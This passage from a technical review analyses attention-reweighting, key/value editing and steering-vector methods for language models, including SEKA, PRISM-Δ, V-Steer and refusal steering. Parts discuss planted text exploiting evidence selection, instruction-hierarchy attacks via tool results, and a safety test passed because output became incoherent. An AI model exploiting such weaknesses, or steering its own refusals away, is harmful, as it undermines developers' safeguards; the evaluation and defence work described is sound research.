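The other term, $b_i$, is largest at the start of the prompt. At $\eta = 1$, in a head with $\Delta = 1$, it multiplies the first token's weight before normalization by 2.7 but the hundredth token's by only 1.01, so most of an article gets almost no boost. Since the first token is usually an attention sink, GAME may work mainly by making some heads less active and others more active. A version that boosted the whole source equally did worse (54.3% on XSum), which fits this explanation better than the idea that the model attends more to the article.

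Editing attention also changes the ratios that the classifier uses, so a higher classifier score after an edit doesn't show that the text is better. The final results don't have this problem because GPT-4o judged the summaries. However, the model wrote nonsense at edit strengths above 2, and when Wang and colleagues set the classifier's threshold too high, the method rewrote correct passages and accuracy fell.

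*MHSA* (2026), a method for models that take images, replaces the fixed formula with a small network that produces a correction for each attention map. A hallucination detector evaluates the attention during training, so there is the same risk that the network learns to pass the detector's check without improving the answer.

### When the chosen evidence is wrong

A method that selects its own evidence will sometimes select the wrong text, and a strong boost makes the mistake worse. Suppose the sentence containing the answer has 0.10 of a steered head's attention, and AutoPASTA selects a different sentence that has 0.05. PASTA's rule raises the wrong sentence's share to 0.84 and reduces the right sentence's share to less than 0.02.

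There is only partial evidence on how often this happens. When the right document was in the middle of 20, it was not among the three that received the most attention in about a third of cases, even after correction for position. The size of the resulting harm is unknown, because the papers on AutoPASTA and LLMSteer report average scores that mix good and bad choices. Those averages show only that the benefits outweighed the harm on the questions tested.

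Zhang, Yu and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they gave Vicuna-7B four extra passages that a search system had ranked as relevant. AutoPASTA's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 9.5 points to 4.3. But accuracy with a plain prompt also fell by more than half, so wrong choices may not be the main reason the gain shrank. In nearly all their other tests, the model received only the passage or passages containing the evidence, which made a completely wrong choice less likely.

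Two simple experiments would fill the gap. One is to report accuracy separately for questions where the selected sentence did and didn't contain the answer. The other is to deliberately select a wrong sentence and count how many previously correct answers change. The second would also help assess a security risk, because anyone who can add text to a document could write a sentence that looks like the best evidence for a false answer, and AutoPASTA would then increase that sentence's influence. None of the experiments with AutoPASTA or LLMSteer included planted text.

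## Editing the keys and values of chosen text

Editing the keys and values of a marked passage can also strengthen its influence, without changing fast attention code such as FlashAttention.

A key affects a head's output only through the attention scores. If a method adds a vector $\Delta_j$ to the key of token $j$, that token's score becomes

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + \Delta_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij} + \frac{q_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

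The extra term depends on the current query $q_i$. A term of 1.0 multiplies the token's weight before normalization by 2.7, while a term of −1.0 for another query multiplies it by 0.37. InstABoost's constant would have raised both weights by the same factor. A key edit can therefore strengthen a passage mainly for queries to which it is relevant, but it can also weaken a passage it was meant to strengthen.

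Editing a token's value changes what a head copies from that token but not the head's attention weights. The edit can still change attention weights in later layers, because those layers compute their queries and keys from the edited output.

### SEKA

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), from Li, Niu and colleagues, edits keys. It first learns how a token's key changes when the token becomes relevant to a question. GPT-4o wrote 100 examples for this, each with two unrelated sentences and a question about each. In one example, a sentence describes a portfolio manager who allocates capital across equities and bonds. The language model processes this sentence alone, after a relevant question about what the manager allocates, and after an unrelated question about a climate model. The question comes before the sentence because a token's key can depend only on earlier text.

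Each time, SEKA records the keys of the answer, "capital". In some heads of a small Qwen3 model, these keys moved in a consistent direction when the question became relevant.

For each head, let the rows of $H$ be the keys from the sentences alone, and the rows of $H^+$ the keys of the same $n$ tokens after a relevant question. SEKA multiplies the two matrices and applies a singular value decomposition:

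$$\Omega^+ = \frac{1}{n} H^\top H^+ = U S V^\top$$

Each entry of $\Omega^+$ is the average product of one coordinate from the first set of keys and one from the second. The decomposition splits this matrix into directions, the columns of $U$, and gives each a strength, listed in $S$. SEKA keeps enough of the strongest directions to account for a chosen share of the total strength, between 70% and 99.8% in the experiments. These directions span what Li, Niu and colleagues call the relevance subspace.

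When the model reads a real prompt, SEKA edits the key of each marked token:

$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of the key that lies in the subspace, and the gain $g$ sets the strength of the edit. The part inside the subspace grows by a factor of $1+g$ and the rest stays the same. If a key were (3, 4) and the subspace were the first axis, a gain of 1 would change the key to (6, 4). (The full method halves this term and adds a similar one built from irrelevant questions, but the best gain for the second term was zero in 12 of 15 settings.)

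Combining the two formulas shows that SEKA enlarges the part of the attention score that comes from the subspace. If that part is negative, a positive gain lowers attention to the marked text. This may be why the best gain for Gemma 3 12B on the pronoun task was −0.5.

SEKA edits a head only if the average distance between the answer's keys after a relevant question and after an irrelevant one exceeds a threshold. These distances were largest in the middle and late layers, where other researchers have found most retrieval heads.

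Li, Niu and colleagues tested how much the learned directions matter by replacing them with random ones in the same heads. On CounterFact, where the marked text is the newer of two conflicting facts, Qwen3-4B scored 45.0% without steering, 95.0% with random directions and 99.0% with learned ones. Random directions gave more than 90% of the gain, likely because a random subspace contains a proportional share of most scores, so enlarging that share raises scores that were already positive. The learned directions mattered more in Gemma 3 12B, where random ones gave only a third of the gain on the same task, and on the pronoun task, where Qwen3-4B did worse with random directions than with no steering.

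Using random directions in every head was much more harmful. Qwen3-4B's score on the stricter pronoun measure fell from 90.5% to 37.0%. Li, Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that both the directions and the choice of heads are essential, but they don't report results for learned directions in every head, which would have tested the choice of heads separately.

### An adaptive version, and facts in the middle

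SEKA has four settings to tune, and the best values differ widely between tasks. In the Qwen3 models, the best value for the gain setting was 0.16 to 0.19 for pronouns and 1.56 to 2.42 for CounterFact. AdaSEKA is designed to reduce this tuning by adapting the subspace to the prompt. It stores four sets of directions, called experts. One comes from the synthetic examples and the others from CounterFact, BiasBios (the occupation task) and HotpotQA.

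For each head, AdaSEKA takes the query $q$ of the prompt's last token and measures how well it lines up with the five strongest directions of each expert $m$:

$$c_m = \sum_{r=1}^{5} \sigma_m^{(r)}\,\big(q \cdot u_m^{(r)}\big)$$

Here $u_m^{(r)}$ is a direction and $\sigma_m^{(r)}$ is its strength. AdaSEKA divides each expert's number by the largest of the four in absolute value, then uses the results as weights to combine the experts into one matrix $P$.

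This formula depends on the signs of the singular vectors, which are arbitrary. Reversing the matching columns of $U$ and $V$ together leaves the product in the singular value decomposition unchanged, but reversing $u_m^{(r)}$ changes the sign of its term in $c_m$. Whether an expert strengthens or weakens a key may therefore depend partly on which signs the software happens to return. This could be one reason why the best gain for Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact was −5.

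AdaSEKA did better than SEKA on pronouns in Gemma 3 4B (93.8% against 81.5%) but worse on CounterFact in Gemma 3 12B (92.5% against 98.9%). Two of its experts come from training examples in the same datasets it was tested on, so these results don't show how well it would adapt to an unfamiliar task.

Li, Niu and colleagues also tested ordinary SEKA on facts in the middle of long prompts. Each prompt had 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Unsteered Qwen3 models did worst when this passage was in the middle. Marking roughly passages 5 to 25 reversed the pattern, so that accuracy peaked in the middle. Marking all 30 made the original dip slightly worse. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model in both cases.

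The number of edited heads determined how much the pattern changed. Editing 41 or 48 of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value heads made accuracy roughly even across positions, with little loss at the beginning and end. This steering doesn't require knowing which passage has the answer, but it corrects only for position.

### PRISM-Δ

The word "capital" has similar keys whatever question comes before it. The strongest directions in $\Omega^+$ may therefore describe the word and its sentence more than its relevance. PRISM-Δ, from Ge, Liu and colleagues, removes what the two conditions share by subtracting the matrix for irrelevant questions before the decomposition:

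$$\Omega_\Delta = \frac{1}{n} H^\top (H^+ - H^-) = \Omega^+ - \Omega^-$$

Suppose one direction reflects that "capital" is a noun and has a strength of 9 after either question. Another responds to relevance, with a strength of 2 after the relevant question and 1 after the irrelevant one. SEKA would rank the noun direction first. PRISM-Δ would ignore it, because the subtraction leaves a strength of 0 for the noun direction and 1 for the relevance direction. Ge and colleagues prove that any direction on which the two matrices act identically drops out in this way.

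PRISM-Δ also replaces SEKA's yes-or-no choice of heads with graded weights. If $D$ is the distance between a head's keys after relevant and irrelevant questions, and $\delta$ is a threshold, the head's weight is

$$w = \ln\big(1 + e^{D-\delta}\big)$$

and the edit is $k'_j = k_j + g\,w\,P k_j$. Ge and colleagues credit the weights with reducing the effect of noisy heads, but the weights hardly differ. The average $D$ in Qwen3-4B is 0.137. At the threshold of 0.08 that they use for BiasBios, an average head gets a weight of 0.72, and a head whose keys don't respond to relevance at all still gets 0.65. In practice, PRISM-Δ edits every head at nearly the same strength.

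This also explains why PRISM-Δ is less sensitive to the threshold than SEKA. Its accuracy on BiasBios varied by only 0.6 points over thresholds from 0.06 to 0.20, while SEKA lost 3.1 points when its threshold fell from 0.12 to 0.06. But over PRISM-Δ's whole range, the weight of an average head changes only from 0.73 to 0.66.

In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, giving every head a weight of 1 lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 91.4%. If the gain stayed the same, this also made the edit almost 40% stronger in an average head, so accuracy may have dropped because the steering was too strong. Keeping the graded weights but skipping the subtraction gave 91.5%. The graded weights and the subtraction each seem to help a little, and a version with neither still scored slightly above SEKA's 90.9%.

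A second version, PRISM-ΔV, edits values as well as keys, using a separate subspace and separate weights for the values. Ge and colleagues had found that values also shift when a token becomes relevant, often in different heads from the keys. Across the heads of Qwen3-4B, the sizes of the key and value shifts had a correlation of only 0.34, so a head that is good at finding relevant text does not necessarily have values that change much with relevance. Key shifts were largest in the middle layers and value shifts in the late ones.

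### Five models compared

Ge and colleagues tested both versions on five open models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives scores in percent. The scores for PASTA and Selective Prompt Anchoring ("Anchoring") come from Li, Niu and colleagues, who tested the same models. The PASTA scores are for the best of three head selections.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | Anchoring | SEKA | PRISM-Δ | PRISM-ΔV |
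|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasBios, Qwen3 4B | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| BiasBios, Qwen3 8B | 76.2 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 37.0 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| BiasBios, Qwen3 14B | 85.1 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| BiasBios, Gemma 3 4B | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 48.0 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| BiasBios, Gemma 3 12B | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 46.9 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
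| CounterFact, Qwen3 4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3 8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 69.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3 14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 84.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 93.4 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3 4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 80.3 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
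| Pronouns, Qwen3 8B | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 72.6 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3 14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Pronouns, Gemma 3 4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 89.1 | 90.2 |
| Pronouns, Gemma 3 12B | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |

The pronoun scores aren't comparable with those in the original PASTA experiments because Li, Niu and colleagues used a new measure. Under the old one, an empty reply received a perfect score because it contained no unconverted pronouns. The new measure also accounts for whether the rest of the text is preserved.

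Key editing had its clearest advantage on CounterFact, where PRISM-Δ scored at least 98% on every model and marking text with asterisks always scored below 58%. SEKA scored nearly as high as PRISM-Δ, so this task barely distinguishes the two methods.

On BiasBios, simply marking the chosen text with asterisks in the prompt was often almost as good as these methods. With Gemma 3 12B, asterisks beat both versions of PRISM-Δ, with a margin of 34 of 5,000 answers over PRISM-Δ itself, although PASTA did best. Asterisks also beat SEKA in three of the Qwen3 results and PRISM-ΔV on pronouns with Gemma 3 12B. They had badly hurt the much older LLaMA-7B on the JSON task, so they may work better in newer models, though the tasks differ too. Asterisks are worth trying before editing keys.

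Editing values as well as keys rarely helped. PRISM-ΔV scored lower than PRISM-Δ in 12 of the 15 rows and higher in only two. The largest drop was on CounterFact with Gemma 3 12B, from 98.9% to 93.4%. Ge and colleagues can't explain this drop from their experiments. The value edit may not be the only cause, because they tuned the two versions separately and PRISM-ΔV also used a key gain of 3.0 instead of 1.1.

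The PRISM-Δ paper recommends value editing when text quality matters most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Its fluency measure rewards variety in short word sequences, so repetitive text scores low. On BiasBios, Qwen3-4B scored 4.64 without steering, 3.68 with SEKA, 4.13 with PRISM-Δ and 4.12 with PRISM-ΔV. Editing values as well as keys slightly lowered fluency in all five reported settings. But a language model acting as judge rated the text from PRISM-ΔV more coherent in both settings it judged.

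On the test with 30 passages, SEKA raised accuracy by 3.4 to 3.9 points and PRISM-Δ raised it by 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. These gains are averages over seven positions of the answer.

In one experiment, search software, rather than a person, marked the text. With the best of three search systems, which found 76% of the correct text on BiasBios, PRISM-Δ kept 88% of its gain on Qwen3-4B. So the edit can still work when some of the marking is wrong. Neither this experiment nor the tests of AutoPASTA included text that an attacker had written to look relevant.

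Tuning the gain is a bigger practical obstacle. PRISM-Δ's best gain ranged from −0.3 to 6.0 across models and tasks, and Ge and colleagues don't offer a universal default. As with SEKA, a developer needs labelled examples of the task to find the right gain.

### V-Steer

V-Steer, from Zeng, Lee and colleagues, edits values to enforce an instruction hierarchy. It requires marking both the higher-priority instruction, which it strengthens, and the conflicting one, which it weakens.

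The model first reads the whole prompt, which fills the key-value cache, and computes its most likely first output token $y$. V-Steer then traces the score of this token back to the prompt. The final hidden state is a running total, so its output score is roughly a sum of contributions from separate heads and tokens. In one head, prompt token $t$ contributes

$$c_t = \alpha_t\,\big(r_y \cdot \tilde v_t\big)$$

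where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight from the last prompt token, $\tilde v_t$ is the value after the head's output matrix, and $r_y$ is the vector that turns the final hidden state into a score for $y$. V-Steer adds up the contributions of each instruction's tokens. If the lower-priority instruction contributes more, V-Steer edits that head. It multiplies the cached values of the higher-priority instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-priority one by 0.25.

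Suppose the most likely first token in the "Answer in English" example is the French word "La". In that head, the system instruction contributes −0.2 to the score of "La" and the request for French contributes 0.5, so V-Steer edits the head. The table compares the result with that of multiplying the attention weights by the same factors.

| | System instruction | Request for French | Remaining text | Total | Head pushes toward |
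|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | French, 0.30 |
| Values edited | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 1.125 | English, 0.575 |
| Attention weights edited | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | English, 0.51 |

After the value edit, the multipliers on the original values no longer sum to one. In this example, the total rises by only an eighth. In a head that already favoured the system instruction, with attention weights of 0.5 on the instruction, 0.1 on the request and 0.4 on the rest, the same factors would raise the total to 2.18 and could make the head's output vector more than twice as long.

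This may explain what happened when Zeng and colleagues edited every head. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with the system message barely changed (83.9% against 83.5% in one setting), but the share of replies that fell into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%, which is still rare. When they edited only the heads that V-Steer normally leaves alone, 0.38% of replies fell into repetition and compliance was only 5.4%. So the heads that V-Steer selects account for nearly all of the benefit.

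The main test was Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system message and the user give conflicting instructions. For example, the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. The test covered Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. With only the conflicting phrases marked, V-Steer raised compliance with the system message from under 18% to between 70% and 92% in all 12 combinations of model and prompt style.

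A simpler version, V-Simple, marks the entire system and user messages. An application can always do this because it has the message boundaries, even if the conflicting phrases are unknown. V-Simple reached 69% to 89% in 11 of the 12 settings, but only 49% in the other. Trying to find the conflicting phrases from attention patterns worked much worse, reaching at most 57.5%.

The first output token is enough to choose the heads, which is surprising because it reveals little about how many sentences will follow. Perhaps mostly the same heads pass on the user's constraint throughout the reply. Zeng and colleagues also tried a more complete measure that includes effects through later layers and got almost the same results.

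V-Steer does not determine which instruction deserves priority. In another test, both instructions were in the user's message, and one had a more impressive source, such as a CEO instead of an intern. The models followed the instruction from the more impressive source 31% to 61% of the time. When the researchers marked the other instruction as the higher priority, that rate fell to between 8% and 23%.

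V-Steer's results were more modest on IHEval, a broader benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on conflicting instructions rose from 11.3 to 38.3, and to 47.6 when the prompt also explained the hierarchy. Rule-following in single-turn conversations improved most, from 14.5 to 77.1. The score on instructions hidden in tool results stayed at zero without the added explanation. The model also scored zero on that task when the instructions agreed, so this result doesn't indicate whether V-Steer can stop such attacks.

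High scores on safety tests also need checking. In one IHEval task, an attacker tries to make the model print a forbidden phrase. At very high edit strengths, the model stopped writing coherent text and so did not print the phrase, which counted as a successful defence.

### Costs when nothing conflicts

V-Steer can lower performance when the system and user instructions don't conflict, which is the case in most conversations. When the two agreed in IHEval, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell by 2.0 points with V-Steer. Scores in the two safety categories fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points, a serious drawback for a method meant to make system instructions more reliable.

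Zeng and colleagues also measured general ability in the same model. These tests have no conflicting phrases to mark, so the researchers used V-Simple, which weakens the whole user message, including the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the score dropped from 66.1 to 57.6. Scores on tests of instruction-following and reasoning each dropped by about 2 points.

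A milder setting avoids most of this damage. When V-Simple multiplied the user's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25, MMLU fell only to 64.2, while compliance on one Control Illusion setting was 60.6%, compared with 6.8% without steering. When V-Simple did not weaken the user's values, the MMLU score was the same but compliance was 42.5%, so the mild weakening raised compliance without lowering MMLU further.

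A developer could also run V-Steer only when a separate check finds a conflict. The check would need to be accurate, because V-Steer would not protect against conflicts the check missed and would weaken ordinary questions that it flagged by mistake.

### Editing after the model has read the prompt

SEKA and PRISM-Δ edit keys while the model processes the prompt, so later prompt tokens attend to the edited keys. V-Steer makes its edits after the model has processed the whole prompt. By then, the representations of later tokens may already contain information derived from the chosen text before the edit.

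*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows that editing a fact in the cache may barely change a model's decision. In one prompt, a policy allows cancelling an order only if its status is "pending". After the model had read the prompt, Li replaced the cached keys and values of the status with those for a different status. This had almost no effect on the decision in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and produced 14% of the full change in Mistral 7B. Recomputing all the later tokens as well produced the full change.

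The model had stored its conclusion in later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Copying just eight of these tokens from a run that reached the other conclusion transferred 74% to 79% of the decision. But if the model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it read the status again, and replacing the status alone was enough to change the decision in an 8-billion-parameter model.

V-Steer's results on Control Illusion show that late edits can work well. An instruction such as "Answer in English" applies directly to the reply, whereas the cancellation decision combines a rule with a fact. V-Steer may therefore be weaker when a system rule depends on details elsewhere in the prompt, which Control Illusion doesn't test. An experiment could test both kinds of rule by applying the same value edit before and after the model reads the rest of the prompt.

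### Adding learned vectors to the cache

The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* also edits cached keys and values, but it doesn't use marked text. It adds the same vectors regardless of the prompt, to make a model reason in a particular style.

The vectors come from pairs of prompts with worked examples. One prompt in each pair includes step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o, and the other gives only the final answers. In each layer, the method averages the difference between the two prompts' keys at the last token, and does the same for the values. It later adds these average differences, $S^k$ and $S^v$, to the cache at the last token of a new prompt:

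$$k' = k + c^k S^k, \qquad v' = v + c^v S^v$$

The vectors change only one token. Editing that token's key can't change how a head divides attention among the other tokens, because softmax keeps their ratios the same. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) notes a similar limit for prefixes (learned entries placed before the prompt) and calls replacing the content's own keys and values a stronger intervention.

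Cache steering made replies much longer in tests on six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's average went from 156 to 297 tokens. Accuracy improved in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but the average gain across all 24 was only 1.3 points. The average gain was almost zero on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, where reasoning in steps should help most. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did better than cache steering in 11 of the 24 cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved more, from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of harder mathematics problems.

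The method could also select among styles of reasoning. In a test of only 20 questions, a 360-million-parameter model given vectors from suitable examples wrote numbered steps in 95% of replies, chains of cause and effect in 95%, and analogies in 90%. Two less common formats appeared in only 35% and 15%.

Adding vectors to keys seems riskier than adding them to values. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the best coefficient was 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) added vectors throughout the cache to try to make models write more careful code. Only 27% of the output was valid code when both keys and values were changed, but Qwen3-8B's output stayed valid at twice the strength when only values were changed.

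Pustovit's explanation is that these models rotate each key, but not each value, by an angle that depends on the token's position, so adding keys from different positions mixes incompatible vectors. Even the best value edit was only about half as effective as putting the examples of careful code in the prompt. On a 9-point scale for defensive coding, Qwen3-8B scored 0.60 without steering, 1.93 with edited values and 3.67 with the examples in its prompt.

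## Adding steering vectors to heads and hidden states

Like the vectors in cache steering, most steering vectors are the same for every prompt, but developers add them to hidden states or the outputs of attention heads. Nobody has to mark any text, because the vector represents the behaviour the developer wants. It is less obvious whether such a vector changes what the model attends to.

### Computing and adding a vector

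The usual recipe starts from two sets of prompts, $D_+$ with the desired behaviour and $D_-$ without it. The developer records the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position for every prompt, averages each set and subtracts:

$$s = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} h(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} h(p), \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

The first formula gives the steering vector $s$. The second adds $s$, scaled by $\alpha$, while the model runs. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

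Suppose hidden states had only two entries. Two prompts that lead to English replies have hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two that lead to French replies have (0, 4) and (2, 2), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1). A new prompt that would lead to a French reply has the hidden state (1, 2). Adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves this state to (4, 1), near those of the English prompts. Adding it at a strength of 3 moves the state to (10, −1), far from both sets.

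The second entry might reflect something unrelated to language, such as prompt length, if the French prompts happened to be longer. Adding the vector would then change that too. Using more prompts averages out accidental differences, but not those that always accompany the behaviour.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues developed Inference-Time Intervention in 2023 to make LLaMA models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. For every attention head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

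The method keeps the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs at every token the model writes:

$$o_h' = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a unit vector pointing from false answers toward true ones, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. Scaling by $\sigma_h$ gives every head a shift of the same size relative to its normal variation.

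On Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Directions computed from differences of means worked better than directions taken from the probes, and shifting the selected heads worked better than shifting all of them. A stronger shift made the model more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer.

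The shift happens after a head has combined the values and before the layer merges its heads, so it can change attention in later layers but not in the same one. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, a developer can add up the shifts in each layer and store the total as a constant in the model's parameters, which adds no computation when the model runs.

A later test on Llama 3.1 8B found much larger side effects. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that Inference-Time Intervention raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 46.1 to 66.8, but its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.6% across their steering tasks. Adding vectors to the hidden states raised TruthfulQA further, to 76.8, but cut GSM8K accuracy to 14.0%. With this method, the model also scored just 25.0% and 27.5% on two four-option multiple-choice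 tests, about what guessing would give.

These figures probably overstate the harm in normal use. Luo and colleagues shifted all heads, which the original experiments had found to be worse, and they chose the strength that maximised the steered behaviour. (The next section compares the loss of fluency from steering vectors with that from reweighting attention.)

### Choosing heads and setting the strength

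An accurate probe shows that a head's output contains some information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can instead choose heads by testing how their outputs affect the model's behaviour. Function vectors, a kind of steering vector, are built this way. To build one for translation, researchers take prompts with worked examples and shuffle the answers, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat". They then insert head outputs from correct prompts into the shuffled ones and see which heads do most to restore the right behaviour. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

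Such a vector may not put the model in the state that correct examples would have produced. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with translation into Spanish in a Llama model and conversion to the past tense in a Qwen model. They replaced the hidden state of a shuffled prompt with the one from the matching correct prompt. Doing this at the steered layer alone gave less than 2% of the improvement from doing it at that layer and all later ones.

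The vectors worked only when they were much longer than the normal difference between the two prompts. In Qwen, vectors 77 times that length produced 54% of the reference effect, and in Llama, vectors 26 times that length produced 82%. Vectors of normal length did almost nothing. As with the move to (10, −1) in the example, the output is what the developer wanted, but the model is in a state that no prompt in the comparison would have produced. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and chose settings in which steering was strong, so the ratios may differ elsewhere.

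If the right steering strength is hard to find in advance, a method can adjust it at every token. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, by Minjae Kang and Jaehyung Kim, does this with DIRECTER. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of a marked instruction by 100, so it is similar to the key edits in the previous section. It adds no vector, though the paper calls it activation steering. Its way of controlling strength could work with other kinds of steering.

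For each new token, DIRECTER runs the model without steering and then with every layer steered. It accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability it gave its own most likely token. Otherwise it steers half as many layers and tries again, keeping the layers where steering has the most effect on the rest of the network. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered output.

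Suppose the unsteered model gives "La" a probability of 0.5 and "The" a probability of 0.3, and steering makes "The" the first choice. The reply can start in English, because 0.3 is more than half of 0.5. If "The" had a probability of 0.2, DIRECTER would reject it. The check prevents nonsense, but it also prevents steering from replacing a token that the unsteered model gives a much higher probability than any other, which could be a serious weakness when a user's request conflicts with a system instruction.

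Only this check makes multiplying keys by 100 less extreme than it sounds. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 become 50 and −50, so a steered head attends almost entirely to one instruction token or ignores the instruction altogether. Increasing the factor further should change little, and Kang and Kim found that accuracy was stable for factors from 10 to 100,000. They therefore control the steering strength through the number of layers.

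On Llama 3.1 8B, DIRECTER raised the average over seven measures from 70.0 to 76.5 and slowed generation by about 16%. In one test, the model had to answer mathematics problems in a fixed format. The table shows the percentage of its replies in the right format and the percentage with the right answer. PASTA and SpotLight use settings that Kang and Kim tuned on another benchmark.

| Method | Right format | Right answer |
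|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Worked examples in prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

DIRECTER avoided the over-focus that lowered PASTA's accuracy, although worked examples in the prompt did just as well. DIRECTER improved instruction-following less in other models, by 0.3 points in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and about 2 points in two larger Qwen models.

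Some of DIRECTER's benefit may come from something other than emphasising the instruction. In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with DIRECTER and 79.2% when DIRECTER scaled the keys of random prompt tokens instead. Accuracy with random tokens varied by about 1 point between runs, so the 1.7-point gain over no steering is uncertain.

### Two routes through an attention head

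A vector added to hidden states enters the next attention layer through the queries, keys and values. The effect on attention is easiest to see without the normalization step and the encoding of token positions. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be what the vector adds to each query, key and value in a head, and suppose that every token receives it. The new score is

$$s_{ij}' = \frac{(q_i + a)\cdot(k_j + b)}{\sqrt d} = s_{ij} + \frac{a \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q_i \cdot b + a \cdot b}{\sqrt d}$$

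The last term is the same for every token $j$, so softmax cancels it. The middle term differs between tokens and raises attention to those whose keys point in the same direction as $a$, so a steering vector can redirect attention through the queries.

The change to the values works differently:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j + c) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j + c$$

The attention weights sum to one, so the head's output changes by exactly $c$ however the weights are distributed. In the "Answer in English" example, the head would add $0.2c + 0.5c + 0.3c = c$. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, derives this result.

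A vector can therefore act by redirecting attention or by passing through the values as a constant. Part of it skips the attention layer and goes directly to the feed-forward network. We can't determine from algebra which route matters most in a trained model.

### The freezing test

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured the routes for refusal only, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and added it at every token.

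Their freezing test runs the model twice for each new token. The first run has no steering vector, and the software saves the attention weights from every layer. The second run includes the vector but uses the saved weights, so the vector can't change where any head attends. The model picks its next token from the second run. If steering works mainly by redirecting attention, most of its effect should disappear.

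Freezing attention reduced steering performance by 8.83% on average, with a range of 3% to 15% across the models and test sets. Freezing the values in the same way reduced it by 64%. The table also includes two narrower tests, which removed only the vector's direct contribution and kept any changes that earlier layers had made in response to it.

| What the test blocked | Average loss of performance |
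|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8% |
| All changes to values | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to feed-forward networks | 45.2% |

The losses don't add up to 100%, because the routes interact. But the gap between attention weights and values is large and appears in all three models.

The test rules out a large role for the vector's direct effect on attention, but it doesn't measure the indirect effect of the text that steering produces. Both runs process the text so far, including words the steered model has already generated. If steering makes a reply begin with an apology, the frozen attention weights still reflect that apology.

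Cheng and colleagues also looked for each vector's circuit, the set of connections between components that carries its effect. About 10% of the connections in the steered layer and later layers were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Hardly any of the most important connections led into queries or keys.

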